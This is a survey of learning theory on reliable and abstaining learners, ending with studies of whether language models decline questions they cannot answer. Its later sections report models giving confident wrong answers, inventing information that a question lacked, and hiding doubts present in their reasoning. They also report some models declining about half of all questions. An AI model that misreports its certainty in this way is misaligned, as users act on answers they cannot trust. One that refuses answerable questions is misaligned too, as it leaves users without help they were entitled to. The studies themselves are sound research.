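A language model must produce sentences but need not determine exactly which sentences are correct. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this easier task. After each example, a generator outputs a string that has not yet appeared in the text. It succeeds if all its outputs from some step on belong to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists that no learner can identify from texts.

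A generator cannot simply use the first language on the list that contains all the examples. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, that language may contain the whole target and more, and then the generator never leaves it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes, instead works with a chain of languages:

1. Go through the list and keep each language that contains all the examples and lies inside every language kept so far.
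2. After n examples, take the last language in this chain among the first n on the list, and output a new string from it.

The target eventually joins the chain and stays there. Every later language in the chain lies inside the target, so that language's strings are safe to output even if it is not the target itself.

The missing-number class can be listed as the set of all numbers, followed by the sets without 0, without 1, without 2, and so on. The chain then contains the set of all numbers and the set without the smallest unseen number, so the generator eventually avoids that number. If the target is the set without 5, the numbers 0 to 4 all eventually appear, and 5 is the smallest unseen number from then on. Once n is also large enough for the method to reach the set without 5, the generator never outputs 5. If the target is the set of all numbers, every output is correct. The generator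 succeeds in both cases without having to establish whether 5 belongs to the target.

The generator succeeds by leaving out strings that may be correct. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between validity and breadth. Karbasi and colleagues report that generation with breadth is harder than ordinary generation and in some cases as hard as identification. Research on breadth has continued in 2026, for example in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

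A user would also want to know when to trust the outputs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* explains that if the list is finite, every output is correct after a certain number of distinct examples, and that this number depends only on the list. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) calls this *uniform* generation. In *non-uniform* generation, the number may also depend on the target, and in ordinary generation in the limit, it may depend on the order of the examples too. The missing-number class does not allow uniform generation, because the next output may be the missing number after any number of examples.

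Generation has a version of Barzdin's theorem that two learnable classes can have an unlearnable union. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) considers the class of integer sets that contain every integer from some point upward, and the class of integer sets that contain zero and all negative integers. Without using the data, a generator can output 0, 1, 2, … for the first class and −1, −2, −3, … for the second.

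No generator succeeds on the union. At each stage, an adversary presents examples as if the target contained only the numbers presented so far and all integers above some large bound. To succeed on such a target, the generator must eventually output a new number above the bound. The adversary then permanently excludes that number from the real target, presents the next integer from 0, −1, −2, …, and starts again with a larger bound. The resulting set contains zero and all negative integers, so it belongs to the second class, but the generator outputs infinitely many numbers outside it. This does not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, because the theorem covers only countable collections and the union is uncountable.

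Their theorem also does not cover targets outside the list. Suppose the generator for the missing-number class receives a text for the even numbers. The smallest unseen number is always 1, so the generator avoids 1. If it picks the smallest number that remains, it eventually outputs 3 at every step, which is wrong. A generator that outputs a different string each time gives no warning either, since its outputs keep changing whether they are right or wrong.

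## Learners that answer "I don't know" to single questions

A reliable learner signals failure by never settling, and a refuting learner gives up on the whole target. But a user often needs the answer to a single question and wants to know right away whether to trust it. A learner that can abstain either answers the question or outputs "I don't know", and its guarantee covers each answer it gives.

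Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, define such learners within Leslie Valiant's model of learning from random examples. In that model, the learner receives labeled examples drawn from a fixed but unknown probability distribution and must usually find a rule that is right about most objects from that distribution. Rivest and Sloan instead ask for a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". Reliability in this sense concerns individual answers, whereas reliability in the limit concerns convergence.

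A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so Rivest and Sloan also require the learner to be useful. For any chosen ε and δ, the learner must run in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a program that abstains on at most a fraction ε of the objects.

### Answering only when all remaining hypotheses agree

The learner starts with a class of hypotheses that is assumed to contain the target. The hypotheses that agree with all the data so far form the *version space*. When a question arrives, the learner compares their answers. If they all agree, it gives that answer, which must be correct because the target is one of them. If they disagree, it answers "I don't know".

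*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no learner that never errs can answer more questions than one that answers whenever all hypotheses in the version space agree. If two hypotheses in the version space disagree about a question, either could be the target, so any answer would be wrong for one of them.

For example, points in a row are numbered 1 to 1,000. The correct answer is "no" for every point below some threshold and "yes" from the threshold on. The threshold can be at any of the points or beyond the last one, so there are 1,001 hypotheses.

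A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can use the halving algorithm, which predicts what most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Starting from 1,001 hypotheses, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and a tenth mistake would leave fewer than one hypothesis.

Suppose the learner may never err and is asked about points 1, 2, 3, … in order, with the correct answer always "no". At point 1, only the hypothesis with its threshold at 1 gives "yes", but that single disagreement makes the learner abstain. The answer "no" then eliminates only that hypothesis. The same thing happens at each later point, so the learner abstains on all 1,000. On the same questions, a majority vote makes no mistakes if it resolves ties as "no".

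The learner does much better if the points arrive at random. It abstains only on points between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes". After n random points, the next one falls in this gap only if it is the largest "no" or the smallest "yes" among all n + 1. This has probability at most 2/(n + 1), and summing over 1,000 questions gives fewer than 14 abstentions on average.

### Learning a complicated concept in steps

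Rivest and Sloan used the method to learn complicated concepts with a teacher's help. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rules for who counts as a dependent. The teacher breaks the definition into seven steps, such as "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college", and gives examples of one step at a time. Each step joins two attributes or earlier steps with "and" or "or", possibly with negations, which keeps K, the number of candidates for the step, manageable.

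For each step, the learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples. To learn a later step, it uses only examples on which all the candidates for each earlier step agree, because the earlier steps' values are certain only on those examples. The final program abstains when the candidates for any step disagree. For example, it might abstain on a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents have all died, a case too rare to have appeared among the examples.

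With enough examples, each surviving candidate is very likely to be wrong on at most a fraction ε/(7K) of the objects. The candidates for one step can then disagree on at most K times that fraction, or ε/7, so the seven steps together cause abstentions on at most a fraction ε. The program can also identify which step caused an abstention, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that step.

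### Questions in the worst possible order

Random examples are a poor model for a learner whose own actions determine what it encounters. A robot that turns left at every junction learns nothing about what lies to the right. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, therefore let an adversary choose the questions. In their *KWIK* model, named after the paper's title, the learner knows a class H that contains the target, and a run repeats these steps:

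1. The environment chooses any input.
2. The learner predicts the target's output or abstains.
3. If it abstains, it observes the output, possibly with random noise. If it predicts, it observes nothing.

A run fails if any prediction differs from the true output by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions must also stay below a fixed bound, whatever inputs the learner receives.

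Li and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that looks for the lowest-cost path among three. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It takes the middle path, observes a total cost of 13, and finds weights that fit this total. These weights are wrong and give a cost of 14 for each of the other paths, so the agent stays on the middle path forever, even though the top path has a cost of only 12. A KWIK learner would treat a cost as known only if the data determine it. The data don't determine the weight of one of the top path's features, so the learner would answer "I don't know" for that path, giving the agent a reason to try it.

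For a finite class of |H| hypotheses without noise, the version-space method abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because the observation after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis. The threshold example reaches this bound. Infinite classes can require fewer abstentions. If the target gives the distance from an unknown point in the plane, three are enough, since three circles whose centers are not on one line meet in at most one point. With noise, the learner has to average repeated observations. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it abstains about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times, or 185 times for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

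KWIK learners can be combined, much as reliable learners can be under Minicozzi's theorem. Without noise, the combined learner abstains if any of its component learners abstains or if two of them disagree. It then receives the correct output and drops every component that predicted something else. With k components, disagreements cause at most k − 1 abstentions, in addition to the components' own abstentions.

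For some simple classes, however, a KWIK learner may have to abstain a very large number of times. One example is the class of rules that require some of n yes-or-no attributes to have particular values. A learner that may err can learn these rules with n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of abstentions that grows like 2^(n/2). A longer version by Li, Littman and colleagues (2011) also demonstrates uses of KWIK learning in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from the rewards of their actions.

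### How much an error-free classifier can answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener return to random questions and measure how many the learner can answer. The learner receives m labeled examples, then outputs a classifier and a rule for choosing which questions to answer. The *coverage* is the probability that the learner answers a new question from the same distribution. They require the classifier to be right on every question it answers, which they call perfect learning.

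For a finite class, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the version-space method has coverage of at least

1 − (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where N is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible questions, whichever is smaller. In the threshold example, N is 1,000, so 10,000 examples guarantee coverage of at least 93% with 95% confidence.

The proof of the bound starts with any set of hypotheses that disagree on more than a share ε of the questions. These hypotheses can all fit the m examples only if no example falls in their region of disagreement, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^N such regions, so the probability that at least one such set fits all the examples is at most 2^N · (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

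An ordinary learner, which answers every question, needs far fewer examples because its error depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, any threshold that fits the data errs on at most about 0.1% of questions. The bound on coverage is loose for thresholds, but El-Yaniv and Wiener show that it is nearly the best possible for finite classes in general. Their example is the class in which each hypothesis gives "yes" at exactly one point, so each "no" eliminates only one hypothesis.

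A learner for an infinite class may have no coverage at all. Suppose a straight line separates the "yes" points from the "no" points, and all points lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other. A new point on either arc sticks out beyond the straight line between its neighbors, so some separating line still puts it on the other side. The learner must therefore abstain on every new point, however many examples it has seen. But El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the learner has substantial coverage, given enough examples, if the points come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The learner is also easy to run. It adds the new point to the data once as a "yes" and once as a "no", and abstains if a line can separate the data both times.

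Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, found similar obstacles for Rivest and Sloan's model, in which no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles reliably and usefully. Intervals on a line show why, because even if every answer so far has been "no", a tiny interval of "yes" could still lie around any unseen point.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a general test for this problem, the *star number*. It is the largest s for which there are a hypothesis h and s questions such that, for each question, some other hypothesis in the class disagrees with h on that question and agrees with h on the rest. Thresholds have star number 2. Intervals have an infinite star number, because h can answer "no" everywhere while a separate tiny interval covers each question. If s is finite, an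 error-free learner needs to abstain at most about s · log T times on T random questions. If s is infinite, no error-free learner can guarantee an abstention rate that shrinks to zero for every distribution.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Allowing a learner even one mistake can eliminate most of its abstentions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), an adversary chooses the questions, but the learner sees the correct answer after each one, whether or not it abstained.

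With one mistake allowed, the learner counts the remaining hypotheses that disagree with the more popular answer. If there are fewer than √|H| of them, it gives the popular answer, and otherwise it abstains. In the threshold example, √1,001 is about 31.6, so every abstention before the mistake eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, and there can be at most 31 such abstentions. A mistake leaves at most 31 hypotheses, and the learner can then switch to the error-free method, which abstains at most 30 more times. The learner therefore abstains at most 61 times in total, instead of 1,000.

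This learner never abstains on the ascending questions that the error-free learner did badly on, because only one remaining hypothesis predicts "yes" on each question. If the threshold is at 600, the learner makes its one mistake there, which leaves only the correct hypothesis.

Sayedi and colleagues connect the problem to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With a single egg, one has to try every floor in turn, but a second egg allows larger steps. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake. Adjusting the cutoff as in the puzzle's solution reduces the number of abstentions with one mistake to about √(2|H|). With k mistakes, it is at most (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)). For 1,001 thresholds, this gives:

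| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | About 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0, by majority vote |

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places learning with a limited number of mistakes between ordinary online learning, which allows no abstentions, and KWIK, which allows no mistakes. If one mistake is allowed, at most one answer in the whole run is wrong, but until that mistake happens, any answer the user receives could be the wrong one.

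Keeping a list of all hypotheses can take exponential time, so Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for particular classes. In one class, the answer is "yes" if an object has at least one of several relevant attributes, and the learner doesn't know which of the n attributes are relevant. When an object has no attribute already known to be relevant, the learner answers "yes" if two or more of its attributes have unknown status and abstains if exactly one does. A mistake then shows that at least two attributes are irrelevant, and an abstention settles the status of one. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most n − 2M times, so it can make at most n/2 mistakes, while an ordinary learner may make n. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2014) later gave fast algorithms for this class with a nearly optimal trade-off between mistakes and abstentions.

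### Test data unlike the training data

A predictor in use often meets cases unlike those it learned from. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), an article on AI safety, argues that standard guarantees are too weak for such cases if a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic. The error-free method never answers any question wrongly as long as the target is in the class, but when the class consists of intervals, it may abstain on every new point.

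*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a small error rate instead. The learner receives labeled examples from a distribution P and a batch of unlabeled test questions, which an adversary may have chosen. It must give few wrong answers on the test questions, and it must be a learner that would reject few questions drawn from P. It may reject any number of the test questions, since they may have nothing in common with the training data.

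The guarantee holds for every class of finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which functions in the class give every possible combination of answers. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives "yes" at one point and "no" at a later one. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so Goldwasser and colleagues' method covers them even though their star number is infinite.

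This setting is now called *PQ learning*, where Q is the test distribution. Two papers from May 2026 develop it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial classifier to the training data, then compares the unlabeled training and test data to decide where to trust the classifier. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a learner that rejects individual questions by dividing the inputs into regions, running a coarser learner on each region, and rejecting the regions where the coarser learner fails. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to an agent that imitates an expert and can hand control back when its environment behaves differently from before.

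### Adversarial questions mixed with ordinary ones

Goldwasser and colleagues' learner sees the whole batch of test questions before it answers. Goel and colleagues study a learner that must handle a stream of T questions one at a time. An adversary may supply most or all of them, and the rest are "clean", meaning drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The learner doesn't know which questions are clean, but it receives the correct answer after each one. Its error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of clean questions on which it abstains, so abstaining on an adversary's question adds no error.

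If the learner had to answer every question, an adversary could force a mistake every time, even on thresholds between 0 and 1, by always asking about a point where the answer is still open. The error-free learner avoids these mistakes by abstaining, and it abstains on at most about 2 log T clean questions.

For intervals, the learner needs to risk a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues have it answer "no" between two neighboring points that are both "no", answer "yes" between two that are both "yes", and abstain elsewhere. If the target is a single interval, the learner errs at most once, when it discovers the interval, and its abstentions on clean questions grow only like log T.

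For a class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues obtain an average of at most d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions on clean questions, if the learner knows the clean distribution. The learner measures its uncertainty by the probability that the remaining hypotheses allow every combination of answers on k fresh clean points. It starts with k = d and handles each question as follows:

1. Calculate what this probability would become if the answer were "yes", and what it would become if the answer were "no".
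2. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, abstain. Otherwise, give the answer with the larger value.
3. When the probability becomes very small, reduce k by one. Once k reaches 1 and this probability is also very small, use the error-free method.

Each mistake reduces the probability by at least 40%, because the correct answer was the one with the smaller value, so the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes for each k. The learner seldom abstains on clean questions. If both answers often left the probability high, k + 1 clean points would often allow every combination of answers, but the learner reduced k to its current value only after this had become very unlikely. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026) combines these probabilities for different k into a single measure and removes one factor of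 d from both bounds.

Learners can do much better when they know the clean distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that without this knowledge, total error must grow at least as fast as √T for some class of VC dimension 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), from the same month, shows that abstention still works for every class of finite VC dimension if the adversary fixes its questions in advance. Its learner combines many weak learners, makes about T^(3α) mistakes, and abstains on about T^(1−α) clean questions, where α can be set between 0 and 1/3. Setting α to 1/4 keeps both numbers to about T^(3/4).

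Yu and Blanchard also prove that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner must make at least about T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) unnecessary abstentions on T questions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that makes 100 mistakes on a million questions from such a class must abstain unnecessarily about 10,000 times. An earlier algorithm by Goel and colleagues matches this bound for VC dimension 1, up to logarithmic factors. Yu and Blanchard's method also works against adversaries that react to the learner if the class has extra structure, as linear classifiers do. They leave open whether any method can handle such adversaries for all classes of finite VC dimension.

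### When the target is outside the class

The guarantees so far assume that the target belongs to a known class. Reliability in the limit also covers functions the learner cannot learn.

Suppose a KWIK learner for the threshold class is given a target that is "yes" only from 400 to 600. It abstains at 399 and observes "no", then abstains at 400 and observes "yes". Only the threshold at 400 fits both observations, so the learner never abstains again. It wrongly answers "yes" at all 400 points from 601 to 1,000. A KWIK learner observes outputs only when it abstains, so it cannot detect these errors, and the run looks excellent to the user because it has only two abstentions.

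Li and colleagues require the bound on abstentions to hold even when the target is outside the class, but they do not require accurate predictions in that case. Their version-space algorithm can detect that the class is wrong if no hypothesis is left. This never happens with noise-free yes-or-no questions, because the learner abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one survives whichever answer it observes. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to targets outside the class.

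Some models, such as those of Sayedi and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, give the learner the correct answer after every question. When a learner designed to make no errors first answers wrongly, the correct answer rules out all its remaining hypotheses and exposes the problem, but by then the user has received a wrong answer.

A learner can avoid the assumption by memorizing answers. It abstains on each new question and repeats the observed answer if the question is repeated. Without noise, it never errs, whatever the target. But if the target is unrestricted, the data give no information about the answer to a new question, so no learner that never errs can do better.

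Neither guarantee implies the other. A reliable learner can learn the finite-support class in the limit, but a learner that must never predict a wrong value would abstain on every new input, since the next value could be anything. The self-describing class has no reliable learner on the recursive functions. But if questions about a member f of that class arrive in the order 0, 1, 2, …, a learner can abstain on the first question, observe f(0), and answer every later question correctly by running program f(0).

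Researchers have also weakened the guarantee so that it applies to any target. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, under certain conditions, a learner can match the best hypothesis in its class on every question it answers, while the region where it abstains shrinks as it gets more data. But the best hypothesis may be wrong. If the questions are spread evenly over the 1,000 points and the target is "yes" only from 400 to 600, the best threshold hypothesis answers "no" everywhere. A learner that matches it can wrongly answer "no" at 500 without warning.

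*Reliable Agnostic Learning* also makes no assumption about the target. It focuses on the more harmful kind of error, such as a filter marking a legitimate email as spam. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that PQ learning is equivalent to this kind of one-sided learning.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (November 2026) drops the assumption for questions that arrive one at a time. Its learner weights a collection of predictors, called experts, each of which may abstain. In one version, the learner abstains if abstaining experts hold more than a fixed share of the total weight. Otherwise it picks one of the other experts at random, according to weight, and gives that expert's answer. When it learns the correct answer, it reduces the weight of every expert that was wrong. It cannot eliminate an expert after one error, as the version-space method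 does, because even the best expert may sometimes be wrong.

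## Whether a learner's own warnings protect its users

The case for reliable learners rests on an argument about the people who use them. In the words of Case and colleagues, reliable machines "don't mislead by converging to bad programs". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Users act on the learner's current conjecture.
2. An ordinary learner can settle on a wrong conjecture with no outward sign.
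3. A reliable learner cannot settle on a wrong conjecture.
4. Users can see when the learner changes its conjecture.
5. So a reliable learner that fails warns its users.

The definition of a reliable learner is weaker than Kinber and Zeugmann's description of it. They write that such a learner "itself recognizes whether its last hypothesis may be or may not be correct", and sends an error message if it is not. But on the function that is 1 at the powers of ten and 0 elsewhere, the finite-support learner keeps one wrong conjecture for 900,000 steps without sending a message.

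### A warning without a deadline

The definition implies that, on every function in the universe, a reliable learner eventually drops every wrong conjecture. This is equivalent to reliability, because a learner that kept a wrong conjecture forever would converge to it, and a learner that drops every wrong conjecture can converge only to a correct one. The learner may also drop correct conjectures, and it may later return to a wrong one.

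A reliable learner eventually drops every wrong conjecture, but in general it cannot guarantee a deadline for doing so. Suppose that a learner attached a deadline to each new conjecture and always dropped wrong conjectures by their deadlines. A user could wait until a conjecture outlasted its deadline and then accept it for good. On every function that the learner learns, this would happen after finitely many steps, and the accepted conjecture would be correct. The class would then be finitely learnable, meaning learnable with a single, final answer. The finite-support class is not finitely learnable, so no learner for it, even a reliable one, can guarantee such deadlines.

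How much protection remains depends on how the user applies the conjecture. Someone who uses it to forecast the next value every day, and can revise the forecast, will not rely on the same wrong program forever. But a warning that may come afterward doesn't help a user who has to make one irreversible decision. Still, an ordinary learner doesn't give even the daily forecaster this assurance.

### When users can test for themselves

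The second premise overstates the danger for some learners. If a learner's conjectures all halt on every input, users can run them on the known inputs and find any wrong values themselves. A reliable learner then only saves them the work of testing.

Testing can fail when a conjectured program may run forever on a known input. In that case, the guarantee gives users something they could not get on their own.

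### What the guarantee leaves out

The third premise is true by definition, but only for functions in the universe. If the universe contains only recursive functions, a user cannot confirm from finite data that the target is in it. A cautious user therefore needs a learner that is reliable on all total functions.

The guarantee is also about the values the learner receives, which may be wrong. Suppose a physical quantity follows the law x² but a faulty instrument doubles every reading. A reliable learner for polynomials settles on 2x² and gives no warning from then on, nor should it, because 2x² is the correct program for the recorded values. Similarly, if the data contain a single misreading and the learner converges, it converges to a program that reproduces the misreading.

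Random errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose the instrument flips a coin at every input and adds 1 to the reading if the coin shows heads. Each program has probability zero of computing the recorded function, and there are only countably many programs, so with probability 1 none of them computes it. A learner that is reliable on all total functions will then keep changing its answer forever, even if the law behind the readings is as simple as x². A learner that is reliable only on the recursive functions may settle on any answer, because its guarantee does not cover such data.

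Some classes, such as the self-describing class, cannot be learned reliably. Users who are certain that their target is self-describing would be foolish to insist on reliability, but they also don't need a warning. The more a user doubts that the target belongs to the class, the more worthwhile it is to give up the ability to learn that class in exchange for the warning.

### Seeing the signal and reading it

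A user who consults the learner once sees only one program number and no history. The fourth premise therefore holds only for users who follow the run or have a record of it.

Even these users can misread what they see. On the powers-of-ten function, each wrong conjecture lasts longer than the one before, so anyone who takes long stability as evidence of success will grow more confident with each failure. And a user who has seen many mind changes before a correct answer has some reason to stop paying attention to them.

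A definite refusal is easier to use than a failure to settle. Jain, Kinber and colleagues point out in *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably* that a user whose learner signals that it cannot learn the target can respond by modifying the learner, changing the set of hypotheses or asking for less. When a learner signals failure by never settling, users can't tell when to begin these repairs, because any mind change may be the last.

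The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A reliable learner protects users from permanent error if they follow its output, can revise their decisions, have accurate data and have chosen a large enough universe. There is still no limit on how long a temporary error may last.

### Do language models flag what they cannot answer?

People who use chatbots also act on the current answer, often with no other evidence. No current language model has the guarantee that defines a reliable learner. Nobody has specified a universe of questions on which a model must eventually withdraw its wrong answers, and a model that has just given a wrong answer usually gets no more data about the question. Language models also lack the kind of guarantee that KWIK learners and selective classifiers get by assuming that the target lies in a known class. Researchers therefore have to test whether language models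 flag their limits.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of standard mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets and had another language model judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

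No model did well on every set of questions. Performance was nearly perfect on one set with unknown answers, but models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing information. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training them to reason at length before answering made abstention worse, by 24% on average. When they let one of the reasoning models think for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same or declined. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer, and in some cases the model made up information the question lacked. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning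 models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In such cases, a user who reads only the answer does not get the system's warning.

These experiments used models from the time of GPT-4o and o1, and newer models do much better on at least one test. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models could not use search and were instructed to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not change the score. In 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about half of all the questions, instead of declining or answering in part.

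Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. These scores understate the progress, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Yet most of the gain in this model's score comes from knowing more. On the questions it does not get right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of any model on the test. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

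How well a model flags its limits also depends on the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of bacterial species and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models still made up information in 33.6% of cases, with rates for individual models from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the invented names, although it guessed freely on Jackson and colleagues' factual questions. Invented names are an artificial test, but *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behavior on nonexistent concepts is a good guide to its behavior on rare real ones.

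Abstaining can reduce false statements without reducing correct answers, but models can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave responses that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. About half of Llama's other responses were abstentions and half were false, while nearly all of Gemma's were false. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and a user who gets no answer that often may well turn to a system that always gives one.

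### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of the problem on how developers score models. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers select models by such scores, so they end up with models that guess.

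The remedy they propose is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

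*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 received such instructions with 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

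One can also build the incentive into training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reward a model with 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and a value c between them for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". Ordinary reinforcement learning with these rewards often failed. In a maze task where the agent could solve the maze or retreat to a safe square, the agent learned to always retreat at every tested value of c from 0.3 up. Once an agent hardly ever tries anything else, the training signal that could correct it shrinks toward zero.

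Arora and colleagues therefore train the model to maximize

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error).

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a small language model trained this way with c = 0.8 answered 8.9% of the problems wrong, compared with 79.1% under the same training with no reward for abstaining. The success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

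These figures imply that the cautious model declined nearly three quarters of the problems, and that at least a third of the answers it did give were wrong. Its "I don't know" is a useful warning, but users have little assurance that an answer it does give is right. The results show that a model can learn to abstain without anyone labeling which problems are too hard. The language models in these experiments had at most about 4 billion parameters, so whether the method works equally well for the largest models is untested.

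### Changing answers as a warning

Mind changes have a rough counterpart in language models. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such inconsistent answers as typical of a model that responds without enough knowledge.

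The resemblance to a reliable learner is limited, because a learner in the limit changes its conjecture as it receives more data about the target, while the model learns nothing between attempts. Disagreement between attempts shows that the model spreads its probability over several answers. If it chose evenly among 365 dates, two attempts would agree only once in 365 times, so comparing them would expose almost every guess.

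But some errors vary little between attempts. The same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the correct number is 1. If a model always gives one of two wrong answers, two attempts agree at least half the time. If it gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, two attempts agree on that answer in 81% of cases. A model that always repeats the same wrong answer behaves like the learner for the self-describing class on a function outside that class, and comparing its answers does not reveal the error. Developers can also make a model's answers agree by switching off the random choice of words, but this does not make them more accurate.

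Kalai and colleagues measured how far agreement helps in their 2026 experiment. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. Their published scores imply the following percentages of all questions, with no penalty stated in the question:

| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
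|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models, but only about one third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined a third of the questions without it. The remaining wrong answers are ones the model gave twice, or at least judged to be the same. After the check, a quarter of GPT-5's remaining answers were wrong. The check also removed some of every model's correct answers, because a model that gives the right answer 70% of the time will give it twice in a row only 49% of the time.

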